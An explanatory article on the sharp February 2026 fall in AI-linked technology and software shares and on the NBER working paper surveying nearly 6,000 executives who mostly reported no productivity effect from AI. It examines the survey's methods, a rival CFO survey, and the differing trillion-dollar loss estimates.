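# The February 2026 fall in AI-linked shares and the NBER survey of executives on AI and productivity

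## The survey, the fall in shares and the report that linked them

Shares in companies tied to artificial intelligence fell sharply in late January and the first half of February 2026. In February the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, issued a paper on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, most of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firms' productivity. The news site Asia Financial named the survey as one factor in a fall in AI-linked technology shares that had erased over $1 trillion by mid-February. The text of the Asia Financial report was not available, so its exact wording, the other factors it named and the source of its dollar figure remain unknown.

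Figures of about that size were common in the financial press that fortnight. In a Bloomberg article dated 15 February, *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI*, Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026) put the loss for the big technology companies that invest most in AI at more than $1 trillion. On 5 February, Fortune (2026) had printed a figure of as much as $1 trillion in an article about traders' fears for makers of traditional software. On 16 February, Fortune (2026) reported J.P. Morgan's estimate that software shares had lost about $2 trillion. The Bloomberg figure is the closest to Asia Financial's in date and in the companies it covers, so it may well be the origin, though that is a guess. Wittenstein and Vlastelica discuss the reasons for the selling at some length but do not include the survey among them.

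It was still natural for Asia Financial to link the survey to the fall in shares. Investors had bid these shares up because they believed AI would make businesses more productive, and thousands of executives were now reporting that so far it had not. Whether the paper moved any prices is a separate question, and answering it requires knowing something about what kind of document it was and how share prices respond to news.

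### The paper and its authors

The NBER is a private, non-profit body in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and despite its name is not part of the US government. Most of its affiliated economists are university professors who circulate their papers through it. The public knows it best for dating the start and end of American recessions.

A working paper is a complete draft that economists circulate for discussion before a journal has put it through peer review, in which other specialists examine it and may ask for changes. Economics journals often take years, so most new results reach economists and the press as working papers. The NBER does not vouch for the findings, and authors continue to revise them. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) issued *Firm Data on AI* in February and revised it in March. Anyone who traded on it in mid-February can only have read the original. In its abstract, Yotzov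 and colleagues wrote that over 80% of firms reported no impact on either employment or productivity.

The paper has thirteen authors. A catalogue of economics papers lists them alphabetically, as Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), and gives their employers. Seven work at central banks. Kevin Foster, Aaron Jalca, Brent Meyer and Michael Navarrete are at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, one of the US central bank's twelve regional banks. Ivan Yotzov and Philip Bunn are at the Bank of England, and Pawel Smietanka is at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The other six are academics, including Nicholas Bloom of Stanford University and Steven Davis of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. The Atlanta Fed also issued the paper in its own series.

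A hasty reader could see the central banks' names and mistake the paper for an official statement. Central bankers' statements do move share prices, mostly when they concern interest rates, and traders wait for them at known times. But the authors state on the title page that the views are their own and do not represent those of the Atlanta Fed, the Federal Reserve System, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank or the NBER. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Stanford Impact Labs funded the work. A news report that attributes the findings to "the NBER" or to central banks therefore gives them a more official standing than the authors claimed.

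### From productivity to share prices

The fall centred on four companies: Alphabet, which owns Google; Amazon; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and Microsoft. The industry calls them hyperscalers because of the scale of their data centres. Their most important supplier is Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had set off much of the excitement, were not listed on the stock market in February 2026, so investors who wanted a stake in AI mostly bought shares in the companies that funded, housed or equipped it.

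The shares of these large companies had climbed since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Wittenstein and Vlastelica attributed the climb to speculation that AI would bring a transformative boom in productivity. Nvidia and the memory-chip maker Micron gained more directly, because the big companies' spending increased their sales. Between the end of 2022 and the start of 2026, Meta's shares rose by nearly 450% and Alphabet's by more than 250%. Some of Meta's rise was recovery, because its share price had fallen by nearly two thirds during 2022.

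A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. A company with ten billion shares at $200 each has a market value of $2 trillion. If the price falls to $180, its market value falls by $200 billion, even if well under 1% of the shares change hands, because the price in the latest trades is used to value all of them. Market value can therefore fall by $1 trillion within a fortnight without investors taking $1 trillion in cash out of the market.

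The price in turn rests on expected profits. A share entitles its owner to a part of whatever the company earns from now on, so what a buyer will pay depends on what the buyer thinks those earnings will be, with a discount because money in ten years' time is worth less than money today. In the simplest textbook version the company's payouts to shareholders grow at a steady rate for ever, and the price of a share is

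P = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's payout per share, r is the yearly return that investors demand and g is the yearly growth of the payout. With a payout of $5, a required return of 8% and growth of 5%, the share is worth about $167. Lower the expected growth to 4% and it is worth $125. The price has dropped by a quarter, and the company's present earnings have not changed by a cent. No real company grows at a steady rate for ever, but the sensitivity in the formula is real enough. Where a price leans heavily on distant growth, a small change of mind about that growth can cost shareholders a great deal. A piece of research need not reveal anything about this year's profits to matter to the price.

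Capital spending is money spent on assets that last for years, in this case mainly data centres and the chips inside them, and it comes before the profits it is meant to produce. A company pays for the assets at once but spreads the cost over their life in its accounts, so if it pays $60 billion for equipment with a six-year life, it charges $10 billion a year against its profits. Wittenstein and Vlastelica put the four companies' expected capital spending in 2026 at more than $600 billion. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Bloom, 2026), a set of slides for a webinar on 19 February, gives $650 billion for their investment. Customers eventually have to pay enough for AI to cover those costs and leave a profit.

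Whether customers will pay depends a good deal on what AI does for them, and one measure of that is labour productivity. This is output per worker or per hour of work, and the survey measures it as sales volume per employee. If AI lets a firm's 100 employees sell 10,140 units a year instead of 10,000, labour productivity rises by 1.4%, the gain that the surveyed executives expected from AI over the following three years.

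According to Fortune, investors had assumed until the start of February that capital spending would build the AI, that the AI would make companies more efficient and productive, and that revenues and earnings per share would rise as a result. The survey concerns the second of these assumptions. If the firms that use AI get nothing measurable out of it, they will not keep paying more for it, and the sellers will struggle to earn back what they have spent.

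The survey and the share prices are less closely connected than this suggests. The executives' reports of no effect covered the previous three years, whereas share prices depend on the years ahead, and the same executives were mildly hopeful about those. A firm may also pay for AI for a long time without a measurable gain, because it hopes for one later or fears falling behind its competitors. Shareholders could therefore read the abstract either as a warning or as a sign that most of the benefit was still to come.

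### What "linked" can mean

A report that calls a survey a factor in a fall in share prices may mean that the survey lowered some investors' expectations of the companies' future profits and led them to sell shares they would otherwise have kept. This is a demanding claim, because the result had to reach, and be new to, investors with enough money to move the share prices of very large companies. Prices should then have dropped when the paper came out or when the press covered it, and by more than other events that day could explain. Statements from sellers who named the survey as their reason would also support the claim.

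A weaker claim is that the survey added to the many doubts investors already had. Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at Ameriprise, told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that investors had once been comfortable with the big companies' spending as long as the return came eventually, but now wanted to know when it would come. Deutsche Bank, in a note to clients that Fortune reported, described the fall as a readjustment of expectations that had perhaps been too optimistic.

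Investors had some reason to trust the survey's answers more than what executives say on earnings calls, the conferences at which listed companies present their results to investors. Executives have good reason to sound confident about AI on those calls, but no share price to defend when they answer economists' questionnaires. In an article of 17 February on the survey, Fortune (2026) cited a *Financial Times* analysis of earnings calls over the year to September 2025. It found that 374 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had mentioned AI, most of them in entirely positive terms.

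An influence of this sort would be hard to detect in share prices. Suppose a share is worth $200 if the spending on AI pays off and $100 if it does not. Investors who think the chance of a payoff is 70% will value the share at $170. If the survey lowers their estimate to 65%, they will value it at $165, about 3% less. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is a fall of roughly $60 billion. But shares in large technology companies often move by 3% in a day for no identifiable reason, and if investors took a week or two to absorb the paper, its effect would be hard to separate from those of earnings reports and product launches in the same period.

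Another possibility is that the survey was cited only afterwards to explain the fall. A journalist who has to explain a drop in prices by the evening may use a new study with a striking number in it. In that case, the fall would have been just as large without the paper. The press had linked a study to a fall in this way before. In August 2025, Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, reported a drop in technology shares under a headline that also mentioned a sceptical study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The word "after" in that headline gives only the order of events, so readers have to infer the cause.

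This kind of explanation has some value, because a study can accurately describe the worry that led people to sell even if none of them had read it. In the February slides, Bloom, who co-authored the survey, described a "big bet" on AI productivity by AI firms, investors and the US government. If that description is fair, evidence about productivity helps show whether the bet will succeed, and a financial reporter is right to mention it. But the evidence could be relevant to the value of the shares without having affected their price that month.

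Asia Financial called the survey "one factor" in the fall, without saying how much of the fall it caused or which shares it affected. In February investors sold shares in companies that build AI, but also in companies they thought AI would displace, such as software makers, insurance brokers and wealth managers. The finding that AI had so far changed little inside most firms should, if anything, have reassured shareholders in the second group. Anyone making even the weaker claim that the survey added to existing doubts would have to explain why reassuring news led investors to sell those shares.

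## What the executives reported

Yotzov and colleagues added questions on AI to four existing business panels, groups of firms whose managers answer a short online survey every month or quarter. The Atlanta Fed has run the American panel since 2014, and the Bank of England has run the British one since 2016. The Bundesbank started the German panel in 2020, and Macquarie University started the Australian one in 2024. All four teams asked the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. In slides from June 2026, Yotzov and colleagues give the number of firms as 1,100 in the United States, 2,000 in Britain, 2,700 in Germany and 600 in Australia. These rounded counts add up to 6,400, more than the "nearly 6,000" in the paper.

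### How the survey worked

Surveys of executives often leave doubt about who is answering. Paid online surveys attract impostors, who made up as much as 80% of respondents in research cited by Yotzov and colleagues. The American and British teams therefore recruit by telephone, confirm each person's position and company, and don't pay respondents. The German team draws its firms from the official business register. Chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers make up about 70% of the American respondents and roughly 90% of those elsewhere.

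On productivity, the researchers asked executives how AI had affected the "volume of sales per employee" at their firms over the previous three years, and what effect they expected over the next three. Respondents chose among five answers: a large increase (more than 5%), a small increase (less than 5%), no effect, a small decrease or a large decrease. To calculate averages, the researchers counted every small effect as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%. They defined AI broadly, listing technologies from text generation to robotics and self-driving vehicles.

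The researchers weighted each American, British and German answer by the firm's number of employees, so a firm with 1,000 staff counts as much as ten firms with 100. They left the Australian answers unweighted. A statement that 89% of firms saw no effect is therefore closer to a share of employment than to a count of firms. For the four-country figures, the researchers averaged the national results in proportion to the number of responses. Germany supplied more than 40% of the responses and the United States about 17%, although well over half of the four countries' workers are American.

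| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| No effect on employment, past 3 years | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | over 90% |
| No effect on productivity, past 3 years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Average effect on productivity, past 3 years | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% | +0.29% |
| Expected productivity, next 3 years | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% | +1.44% |
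| Expected employment, next 3 years | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% | −0.68% |
| Expected output, next 3 years | +1.06% | +0.50% | +0.81% | +0.96% | +0.76% |

### Many users, few effects

The 69% of firms that use AI are those that ticked at least one item on the list. Text generation was the most common use, at 41%. About 30% used machine learning to process data, and a similar share used AI to create images or other visual content. Only 9% used robotics.

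The American figure of 78% is far higher than the US Census Bureau's, about 18% at the end of 2025. Federal Reserve staff tried to reconcile the two in a note reported on by the trade news site TechInformed. They described the 78% as the share of the labour force working at firms that have adopted AI, whereas the Census figure is a share of firms. Large firms adopt AI more often than small ones, so weighting by employment raises the result. The staff also pointed to differences in question wording and in how much the respondents knew.

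Executives reported using AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week in their own work, which is weak evidence of how heavily their firms use it. About 28% did not use it at all in a typical week, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five. Yotzov and colleagues calculated the average by counting these answers as 0, 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours. American employees reported slightly more use, around 1.8 hours a week.

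The 89% of firms that saw no effect on productivity include most of the firms that use AI. Only 11% of all firms reported any effect, good or bad, while 69% use AI. Even if every firm that reported an effect was a user, those firms would make up 16% of users (11 divided by 69). At least 84% of the firms that use AI, weighted as above, therefore reported no effect on sales per employee.

### How the average can be positive

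The executives' answers nevertheless imply that AI raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over the three years. An average and a majority can differ in this way because a few positive answers outweigh any number of zeros. Take 100 firms of equal size, of which 89 report no effect, nine a small gain, one a large gain and one a small loss. With the researchers' values, the average is

(9 × 2.5 + 1 × 7.5 − 1 × 2.5) / 100 = 0.275%

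The split among the last eleven firms is invented for the example. The result is close to the published average, even though the typical firm in the example gained nothing.

The forecasts work in the same way. About 60% of firms expected no effect on productivity over the next three years either, a result that few headlines mentioned. Another 25% expected a small gain and 12% a large one, which leaves about 3% expecting a loss. If those losses are small, the average is

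0.25 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 7.5 − 0.03 × 2.5 = 1.45%

which all but matches the published 1.44%. More than three-fifths of it comes from the 12% of firms that expected a large gain, and the size of their gain is the researchers' assumption. An executive who expected productivity to rise by 6% and one who expected it to double both count as 7.5%. If the executives in this group had 15% in mind on average, the same answers would imply a gain of 2.35% for all firms. The 1.4% is therefore a less exact number than it looks, and the error could well be on the low side.

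A gain of 1.4% over three years is about 0.46% a year, compounded, and the American forecast of 2.25% is about 0.74% a year. Yotzov and colleagues call the expected gain sizeable compared with the weak productivity growth of many rich countries in recent decades. The average gain reported for the past three years was just under 0.1% a year.

### The forecasts for output and jobs

The researchers did not ask about output, but calculated it by adding the expected change in employment (-0.68%) to the expected change in sales per employee (1.44%), which gives 0.76%, rounded to 0.8%. The fall in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028, out of some 250 million in the four countries. American and British executives expect nearly all of these job losses, while the German and Australian averages are close to zero. In answer to a follow-up question, executives at some of the British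 firms that expected cuts attributed about two-thirds of the reduction to hiring fewer people and the rest to more employees leaving.

British executives had answered the same questions in February to April 2025. Between then and the winter, the share of British firms using AI rose from 61% to 71%, the expected gain in productivity from 1.5% to 1.9%, and the expected loss of jobs from 0.8% to 1.4%. Executives came to expect larger effects even though most had not yet seen AI change their firms.

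The weight these forecasts deserve depends on how accurate executives' earlier forecasts were. Yotzov and colleagues compared past forecasts of sales and employment with the results a year later and judged them accurate. The slopes on their charts are about 0.5, so a firm that forecast sales growth ten percentage points higher than another firm did went on to grow about five points faster, on average. Executives evidently know something about their own firms' prospects, but they overstate the differences between firms. These comparisons cover one-year forecasts, so they don't test a three-year forecast about a new technology.

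The researchers also put the questions to about 3,000 working Americans in December 2025. These employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by about 0.5% over three years and productivity by 0.9%. Executives also expected productivity to rise, but they expected employment to fall. The abstract contrasts the employees' employment forecast with the 0.7% fall that executives across all four countries expected. American executives expected a fall of 1.2%, so the gap between employees and executives in the United States is wider. Executives decide how many people to hire, which is a reason to trust their employment forecast more.

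### "Over 80%" and "nine in ten"

The February and March versions of the paper use the same data, though press readers could reasonably have thought the result had changed. The February abstract put the share of firms with no impact "on either employment or productivity" at over 80%, and the March abstract put it at nine in ten. The body of the February version already gives 89% for productivity and more than 90% for employment.

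The paper does not explain the change in wording, but both versions could be correct. "Over 80%" may describe the share of firms that saw no effect on either productivity or employment, while "nine in ten" describes each result separately. If 89% saw no effect on productivity and about 91% saw none on employment, the share that saw neither must lie between 80% and 89%. Alternatively, the February figure may have been a cautious round number and the March figure a closer one.

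Both wordings remained in use. The Atlanta Fed's edition of the paper, also by Yotzov and colleagues, keeps "more than 80 percent". Fortune's August headline, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), matches the figure in the March abstract.

The June slides give the same main results. Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat the survey every six months, starting with a round from May to July 2026 that would add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea.

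### What the answers can support

To answer the productivity question properly, an executive has to compare the firm's sales per employee with what they would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Sales also change with demand, competition and staffing, so a gain of half a percent from AI would be almost impossible to detect. Some of the executives who answered "no effect" probably meant that they had not noticed one.

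Sales per employee can also miss benefits of AI. If a law firm's staff draft contracts in half the time but the firm wins no more business and keeps all its people, its sales per employee stay the same, even though the staff may be producing better work or going home earlier. That is a serious omission for someone asking whether AI has improved office work, but less serious for an investor, since a firm that gains neither sales nor savings has less reason to pay more for AI.

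Executives reported on the previous three years, a period that began between November 2022 and January 2023. That was about when ChatGPT appeared, and before the release of most of the tools that firms were using by late 2025. Their answers would still reflect a recent gain, but only if it had already reached the firm's sales. The ten-point rise in British use during 2025 suggests that many firms had adopted AI too recently for that. The fieldwork ended in January 2026, so the survey does not cover anything released since.

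Yotzov and colleagues note that the forecasts also omit jobs at companies that have yet to open, because the panels contain only existing firms. They add that they did not ask executives to account for the wider effects of higher productivity, such as lower prices or higher wages, which could create jobs elsewhere.

The paper's most important omission, for the shares that fell in February, is that it has no figures for what firms spend on AI or what AI suppliers earn. A firm counts as a user whether it pays for ten chatbot subscriptions or runs its own models on rented chips. The survey is good evidence that, by the end of 2025, executives across four economies had seen little effect of AI on their sales per employee, but it cannot show whether the same firms were about to spend more or less on AI.

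### A brighter survey from the same winter

Another survey of American executives gave a more positive result. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. Most belonged to a panel that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. On average, the executives reported that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and expected a gain of 3.0% in 2026. Yung (2026) covered the findings for the newswire MNI in *Fed Survey Sees Powerful AI Boost*.

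A gain of 1.8% in one year is about six times the 0.29% that the executive survey found over three years. The difference is surprising at first, because the Atlanta Fed took part in both surveys and one of its economists, Brent Meyer, is an author of both papers.

Much of the difference comes from the question. The *Internet Appendix* (2026) gives its wording, which asked about "output per worker" over the last 12 months. A finance chief can count faster reports and quicker decisions as output, even if the firm has not sold anything more. But the researchers also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives an implied productivity gain, which is much closer to the executive survey's sales per employee. By this measure, the average gain was only 0.6% in 2025, with 1.8% expected for 2026.

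The spread of answers further narrows the gap between the two surveys' results. Asked directly about output per worker, respondents reported a median gain of zero in 2025, and at least a quarter reported a gain of 1% or more. On the revenue-based measure, at least three-quarters of firms showed no gain, so the share that did gain was between a tenth and a quarter. That is not far from the 11% in the executive survey that reported any effect.

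Several other explanations turn out to matter less:

- The finance chiefs were all American, and American executives are more optimistic about the future. But in the executive survey the Americans reported a past gain of only 0.24%, so nationality cannot explain the higher figure for 2025.
- The sample does not exactly match the American economy. When Baslandze and colleagues reweighted it by industry and size, the reported gain for 2025 slipped only from 1.8% to 1.7%, and the implied gain stayed at 0.6%.
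- The researchers counted a gain of 1% to 5% as 3%, where the executive survey counted a small gain as 2.5%. They also had a separate answer for gains above 10%. Both choices raise the average, though the first can add at most a fifth.

Even so, an implied gain of 0.6% in one year is more than twice what the American executives in the other survey reported for three years. The choice of respondents may partly explain the difference. About 24% of the finance chiefs on the panel answered, and the researchers added others through Nasdaq, a professional association and Duke's alumni network. If people enthusiastic about AI were more willing to answer, weights for firm size and industry would not correct for that. Respondents whose firms had invested in AI had also just rated their reasons for investing, which may have reminded them of AI's benefits.

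The finance chiefs also reported their firms' AI spending, which the executive survey did not cover. The median firm spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $35,000 in 2026. For firms with at least 500 employees, the median for 2026 was $300,000. The averages were far higher, at $5.8 million and $8.3 million, because a few very large companies spent so much. Small firms expected to put about 65% of their AI budgets into subscriptions, services and training. Most customers were spending little at the end of 2025 but planned to spend much more, so the outlook for AI suppliers is better than one would expect from the productivity figures alone.

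In the May 2026 version of the paper, Baslandze and colleagues suggest that reported gains exceed implied ones because revenue lags behind. In their account, staff work faster at some tasks but spend much of the time saved on learning and experimenting, and the firm earns more only later. The researchers note that the gain executives reported for 2025 is about equal to the gain that their revenue forecasts imply for 2026. That fits a delay of about a year, but it would also fit optimism among the executives, since the same people made the 2026 forecasts. The researchers list optimism among the weaknesses of survey data. Firms' actual revenues for 2026 would be a better test than another round of expectations.

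## What was lost and the reasons given at the time

While AI-linked shares fell, much of the American stock market held up. On 13 February the S&P 500 was only 0.1% below where it started the year, according to the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/13/2026* (2026). Over the same six weeks, the Nasdaq Composite, which is dominated by technology companies, lost 3%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which covers 30 large companies, gained 3%, and the Russell 2000 index of smaller companies gained 6.6%. Investors were selling shares in particular companies rather than shares in general, and on most of the bad days traders could attribute the losses to a piece of news.

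### Microsoft's results

Microsoft's quarterly results, published on the evening of 28 January, were better than analysts had expected, but its shares fell by as much as 12% the next day and closed down 10% at $433.50. GeekWire put the loss of market value at $357 billion, the company's largest ever in a day. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026) attributed the fall to record spending on AI while growth was slowing in Microsoft's cloud business, which rents out computing power. Only Nvidia had lost more in a day, when its market value fell by $593 billion in early 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap AI model.

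Meta also reported higher capital spending than analysts had expected, but its shares rose. Wittenstein and Vlastelica attributed the rise to its strong revenue growth. At that point investors seem to have accepted heavy spending if a company's sales kept up with it.

Shares in software makers had been falling for weeks. The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF, a fund that holds them, dropped 15% in January, its worst month since 2008 according to The Edge Singapore. Advisor Perspectives (2026) attributed investors' anxiety partly to disappointing results from software makers and partly to an earlier Anthropic product, a work assistant based on the company's coding tool. Investors were already selling when Anthropic released the legal tool that took most of the blame in February.

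### Anthropic's legal tool

On Friday 30 January Anthropic released a set of plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent that carries out office tasks with little supervision. The plug-ins automate work in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. American shares rose on the following Monday. On Tuesday 3 February, investors sold almost every large company that makes its living from legal or business information. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) listed the falls:

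- LegalZoom, which sells legal documents and services online, lost 19.7%.
- Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost nearly 18%.
- RELX and Wolters Kluwer, European providers of legal information, lost 14% and about 13%.
- The advertising group Omnicom lost 11.2%, and the financial data company FactSet 10.5%.

The Nasdaq fell by only 1.4% that day. Fortune (2026) put the total loss for technology companies at $300 billion.

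Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, gave Reuters two reasons for the fall. Investors had long paid extra for software and data companies because subscriptions made their revenue easy to predict, but rapid progress in AI made it harder to predict. AI also lets customers do the same work with fewer staff, which hurts any supplier that charges per user. If a client pays $500 a year for each of 1,000 employees and then cuts 200 of them, the supplier loses a fifth of its revenue from that client. Fortune reported a more drastic argument from Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar, two executives at the data-analysis company Palantir. They said AI had become so good at writing and managing business software that many of the companies selling it could become irrelevant. Palantir sells AI software itself, so they had an interest in investors believing this.

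The case for blaming the plug-ins is fairly good, because shares in companies that sold legal services and information fell several times as far as the wider market. The timing fits less well, because the plug-ins had been public over a weekend and a full day of trading before prices collapsed, although AFP's *Stocks in retreat as traders reconsider tech investment* (2026) dated the announcement to the Tuesday. Perhaps investors needed a few days to consider a product that few of them had used, but Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager at AGF Investments, told Reuters, "Sometimes the market just shoots first and asks questions later."

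Investors sold without waiting for evidence that software companies were losing business. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) noted that two of the leading software makers, ServiceNow and Salesforce, had neither missed their earnings targets nor reported losing customers to AI. It added that the legal tool itself was not yet considered a game-changer. But Anthropic's coding tools had helped change how programmers work during the previous year, and investors could imagine the same happening in other professions.

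Over the next two days, reporters and analysts gave different explanations for the falls. On 4 February Advanced Micro Devices, a chip designer that competes with Nvidia, fell 17.3% despite reporting a higher profit than analysts had forecast. Fortune (2026) noted that more than twice as many companies in the S&P 500 rose as fell that day, although the index lost 0.5%. On 5 February the S&P 500's software and services index dropped 4.6%, its seventh daily loss in a row. Singh and Ahmed, reporting for Reuters, attributed this to the worry that AI tools would disrupt the industry. But Microsoft and Amazon also lost 5.0% and 4.4%, and Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, gave RTHK (2026) a different reason for the selling in big technology companies, saying "The market continues to scream: stop spending."

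Some of the selling that day probably had little to do with AI. Silver and bitcoin each fell by 10% or more, and The National's *Major US stock indexes slide and crypto extends dip* (2026) found no single cause for the retreat from popular investments. Bitcoin investors were closing loss-making trades they had made with borrowed money. Investors in that position often have to sell other assets to raise cash, and many of them probably owned technology shares.

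### Amazon's $200 billion

After trading closed on 5 February, Amazon announced that it would spend about $200 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment. Most of the money was for its cloud unit, Amazon Web Services, and most of that was for AI. Amazon had spent roughly $130 billion on property and equipment in 2025, and analysts had expected about $150 billion for 2026. The shares closed 5.6% lower the next day, their biggest fall in six months. Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026) attributed the fall to worry that the spending on AI might not pay off in the long run.

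Amazon was worth more than $2.1 trillion, so the 5.6% fall reduced its market value by at least $120 billion. The plan exceeded forecasts by $50 billion. Even if shareholders thought all of that extra spending would be wasted, it would explain less than half of the fall. They had presumably also become more pessimistic about the spending they already knew of, or about what Amazon would spend in later years.

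Nvidia rose 7.8% on the same day and the chip designer Broadcom 7.1%, helped by hopes that customers would keep spending. The recovery was broad, and the S&P 500 gained 2%, its best day since May (Choe, 2026, *Dow soars by 1,200 points to top 50,000 for the first time*). Amazon's announcement is the clearest case in the fortnight of doubt about returns, because its shares fell while those of the companies selling it equipment rose. Investors evidently believed that Amazon would spend the money but doubted that it would earn enough back. By the close on Monday 9 February the S&P 500 was just short of its record (Edwards, 2026, *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull*).

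### Cisco and the fall of 12 February

The recovery did not last the week. Investors had begun looking for other industries that AI might take over, and small announcements set off large falls. Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported that insurance brokers fell after the release of a program tied to OpenAI, and that the wealth managers Charles Schwab and Raymond James fell after one from a little-known start-up called Altruist. The property services companies CBRE and Jones Lang LaSalle lost 16% and 15% over the week, and Cushman & Wakefield 20%. According to the Philippine Star (2026), the fear in that industry was of lower demand for office space.

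In the strangest case, shares of large logistics companies, including C.H. Robinson and RXO, fell by as much as 20% on Thursday 12 February after Algorhythm Holdings promoted an AI tool for moving goods by road. Algorhythm was a former karaoke company with less than $2 million in quarterly revenue. Investors probably learned little about C.H. Robinson's future from a press release by so small a company. They were more likely selling on a theme, which traders had started to call the "AI scare trade", according to Gulf Times' *‘AI scare trade’ grips markets amid spending, disruption concerns*.

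That Thursday the S&P 500 fell 1.6% to 6,832.76 and the Nasdaq 2% to 22,597.15. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, lost 12.3%. Its profit and revenue had beaten forecasts the previous quarter, but it indicated that it might make less profit per dollar of sales in the current one. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported analysts' view that this could reflect the price of computer memory, which the rush to build AI had driven up. If so, Cisco's costs were rising because other companies were buying so much AI equipment, which fits neither doubt about returns nor fear of displacement.

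Cisco's results could still have set off selling elsewhere. RTHK's *Wall Street slumps as AI concerns persist* (2026) said the update had helped to sour investors on technology shares. It also reported a suggestion that investors went on to sell Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Amazon because shares in such large companies are easy to sell quickly. Jack Herr, an analyst at GuideStone Funds, called 2026 "a 'prove it' year for AI". The Edge Singapore reported that Dennis DeBusschere of 22V Research saw investors broadly reducing borrowed positions, made worse by a glut of bad news about AI disruption. He also acknowledged that strong jobs figures had contributed by making an early cut in interest rates less likely.

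Nobody can say how much of the day's 1.6% fall each of these explanations accounts for. Two of the comments concern productivity. Choe wrote that people were asking whether companies would see enough profit and productivity from AI to justify the cost, which is close to the subject of the executive survey. By contrast, Adam Crisafulli of the research firm Vital Knowledge, also quoted by The Edge Singapore, thought AI might already be raising productivity and helping the economy, but considered it "a net negative for the stock market".

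An encouraging inflation report helped calm the market on Friday 13 February. Some of the shares that had fallen on Thursday recovered part of their losses, and the S&P 500 ended the day almost unchanged.

### Several different trillions

By then the press had printed several figures of about $1 trillion, which cover different companies and different dates.

The earliest figures concerned software. Singh and Ahmed reported that the companies in the S&P 500 software and services index had lost about $1 trillion between 28 January and 5 February. Ford and Reinicke gave almost the same figure for the seven days to the morning of 5 February, based on the shares in the iShares software fund. Traders called the episode "software-mageddon", and most reports attributed it to fear that AI would displace software. But a good part of the loss reflects doubt about the returns on AI spending. Microsoft,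 by far the largest company in the index, lost roughly $600 billion over just three days, 29 January, 3 February and 5 February. That is more than half the total, and the largest of the three falls followed results that had made investors doubt the company's AI spending.

On 15 February, Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, the big technology companies that invest most in AI, had lost more than $1 trillion over two weeks. Later in the article they put the loss at nearly $1.5 trillion, after listing falls measured from different dates. Microsoft and Amazon had each lost more than 16% since 28 January, Alphabet 11% since a recent peak and Meta 13% since the rally after its results. Microsoft's $357 billion loss on 29 January may explain much of the gap between the two totals, because it falls just outside a two-week period ending on 13 February.

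For a third count, Dogra and Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big tech stocks lose billions as AI spending fears hit valuations*, gave losses for five companies from the start of January to 13 February. They did not print a total, but it is easy to work out. In billions of dollars, for Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and Alphabet in that order, it is

613 + 343 + 256.44 + 89.67 + 87.96 = 1,390.07

or about $1.39 trillion. Apple spends far less on AI than the others, so including it in a loss supposedly caused by AI spending is questionable. Without Apple the sum is $1,133.63 billion, still above $1 trillion. Meta is missing from the list, although it is one of the largest spenders.

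The starting date can affect the size of the reported loss more than the choice of companies does. Alphabet was worth $3.7 trillion on 13 February, $88 billion less than on 1 January. Its 11% fall from its recent peak was a loss of about $460 billion, five times as much, because the shares had risen strongly after 1 January before they fell.

| Companies | From | To | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
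| S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January | 5 February | about $1 trillion | Singh and Ahmed |
| Software shares in the iShares fund | seven days earlier | 5 February (morning) | almost $1 trillion | Ford and Reinicke |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet | about 30 January | 13 February | over $1 trillion | Wittenstein and Vlastelica |
| The same four | 28 January or later | 13 February | nearly $1.5 trillion | Wittenstein and Vlastelica |
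| Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia, Alphabet | 1 January | 13 February | $1.39 trillion ($1.13 trillion without Apple) | sum of figures from Dogra and Murugaboopathy |
| Software companies | peak within the past year | early February | about $2 trillion | J.P. Morgan, in Edwards |

The J.P. Morgan note behind the figure in the last row described a fall of 34% from the peak over twelve months, which had removed about $2 trillion. Edwards quoted the note but wrote that software companies had lost $2 trillion in the previous week, which is about double what the other reports support.

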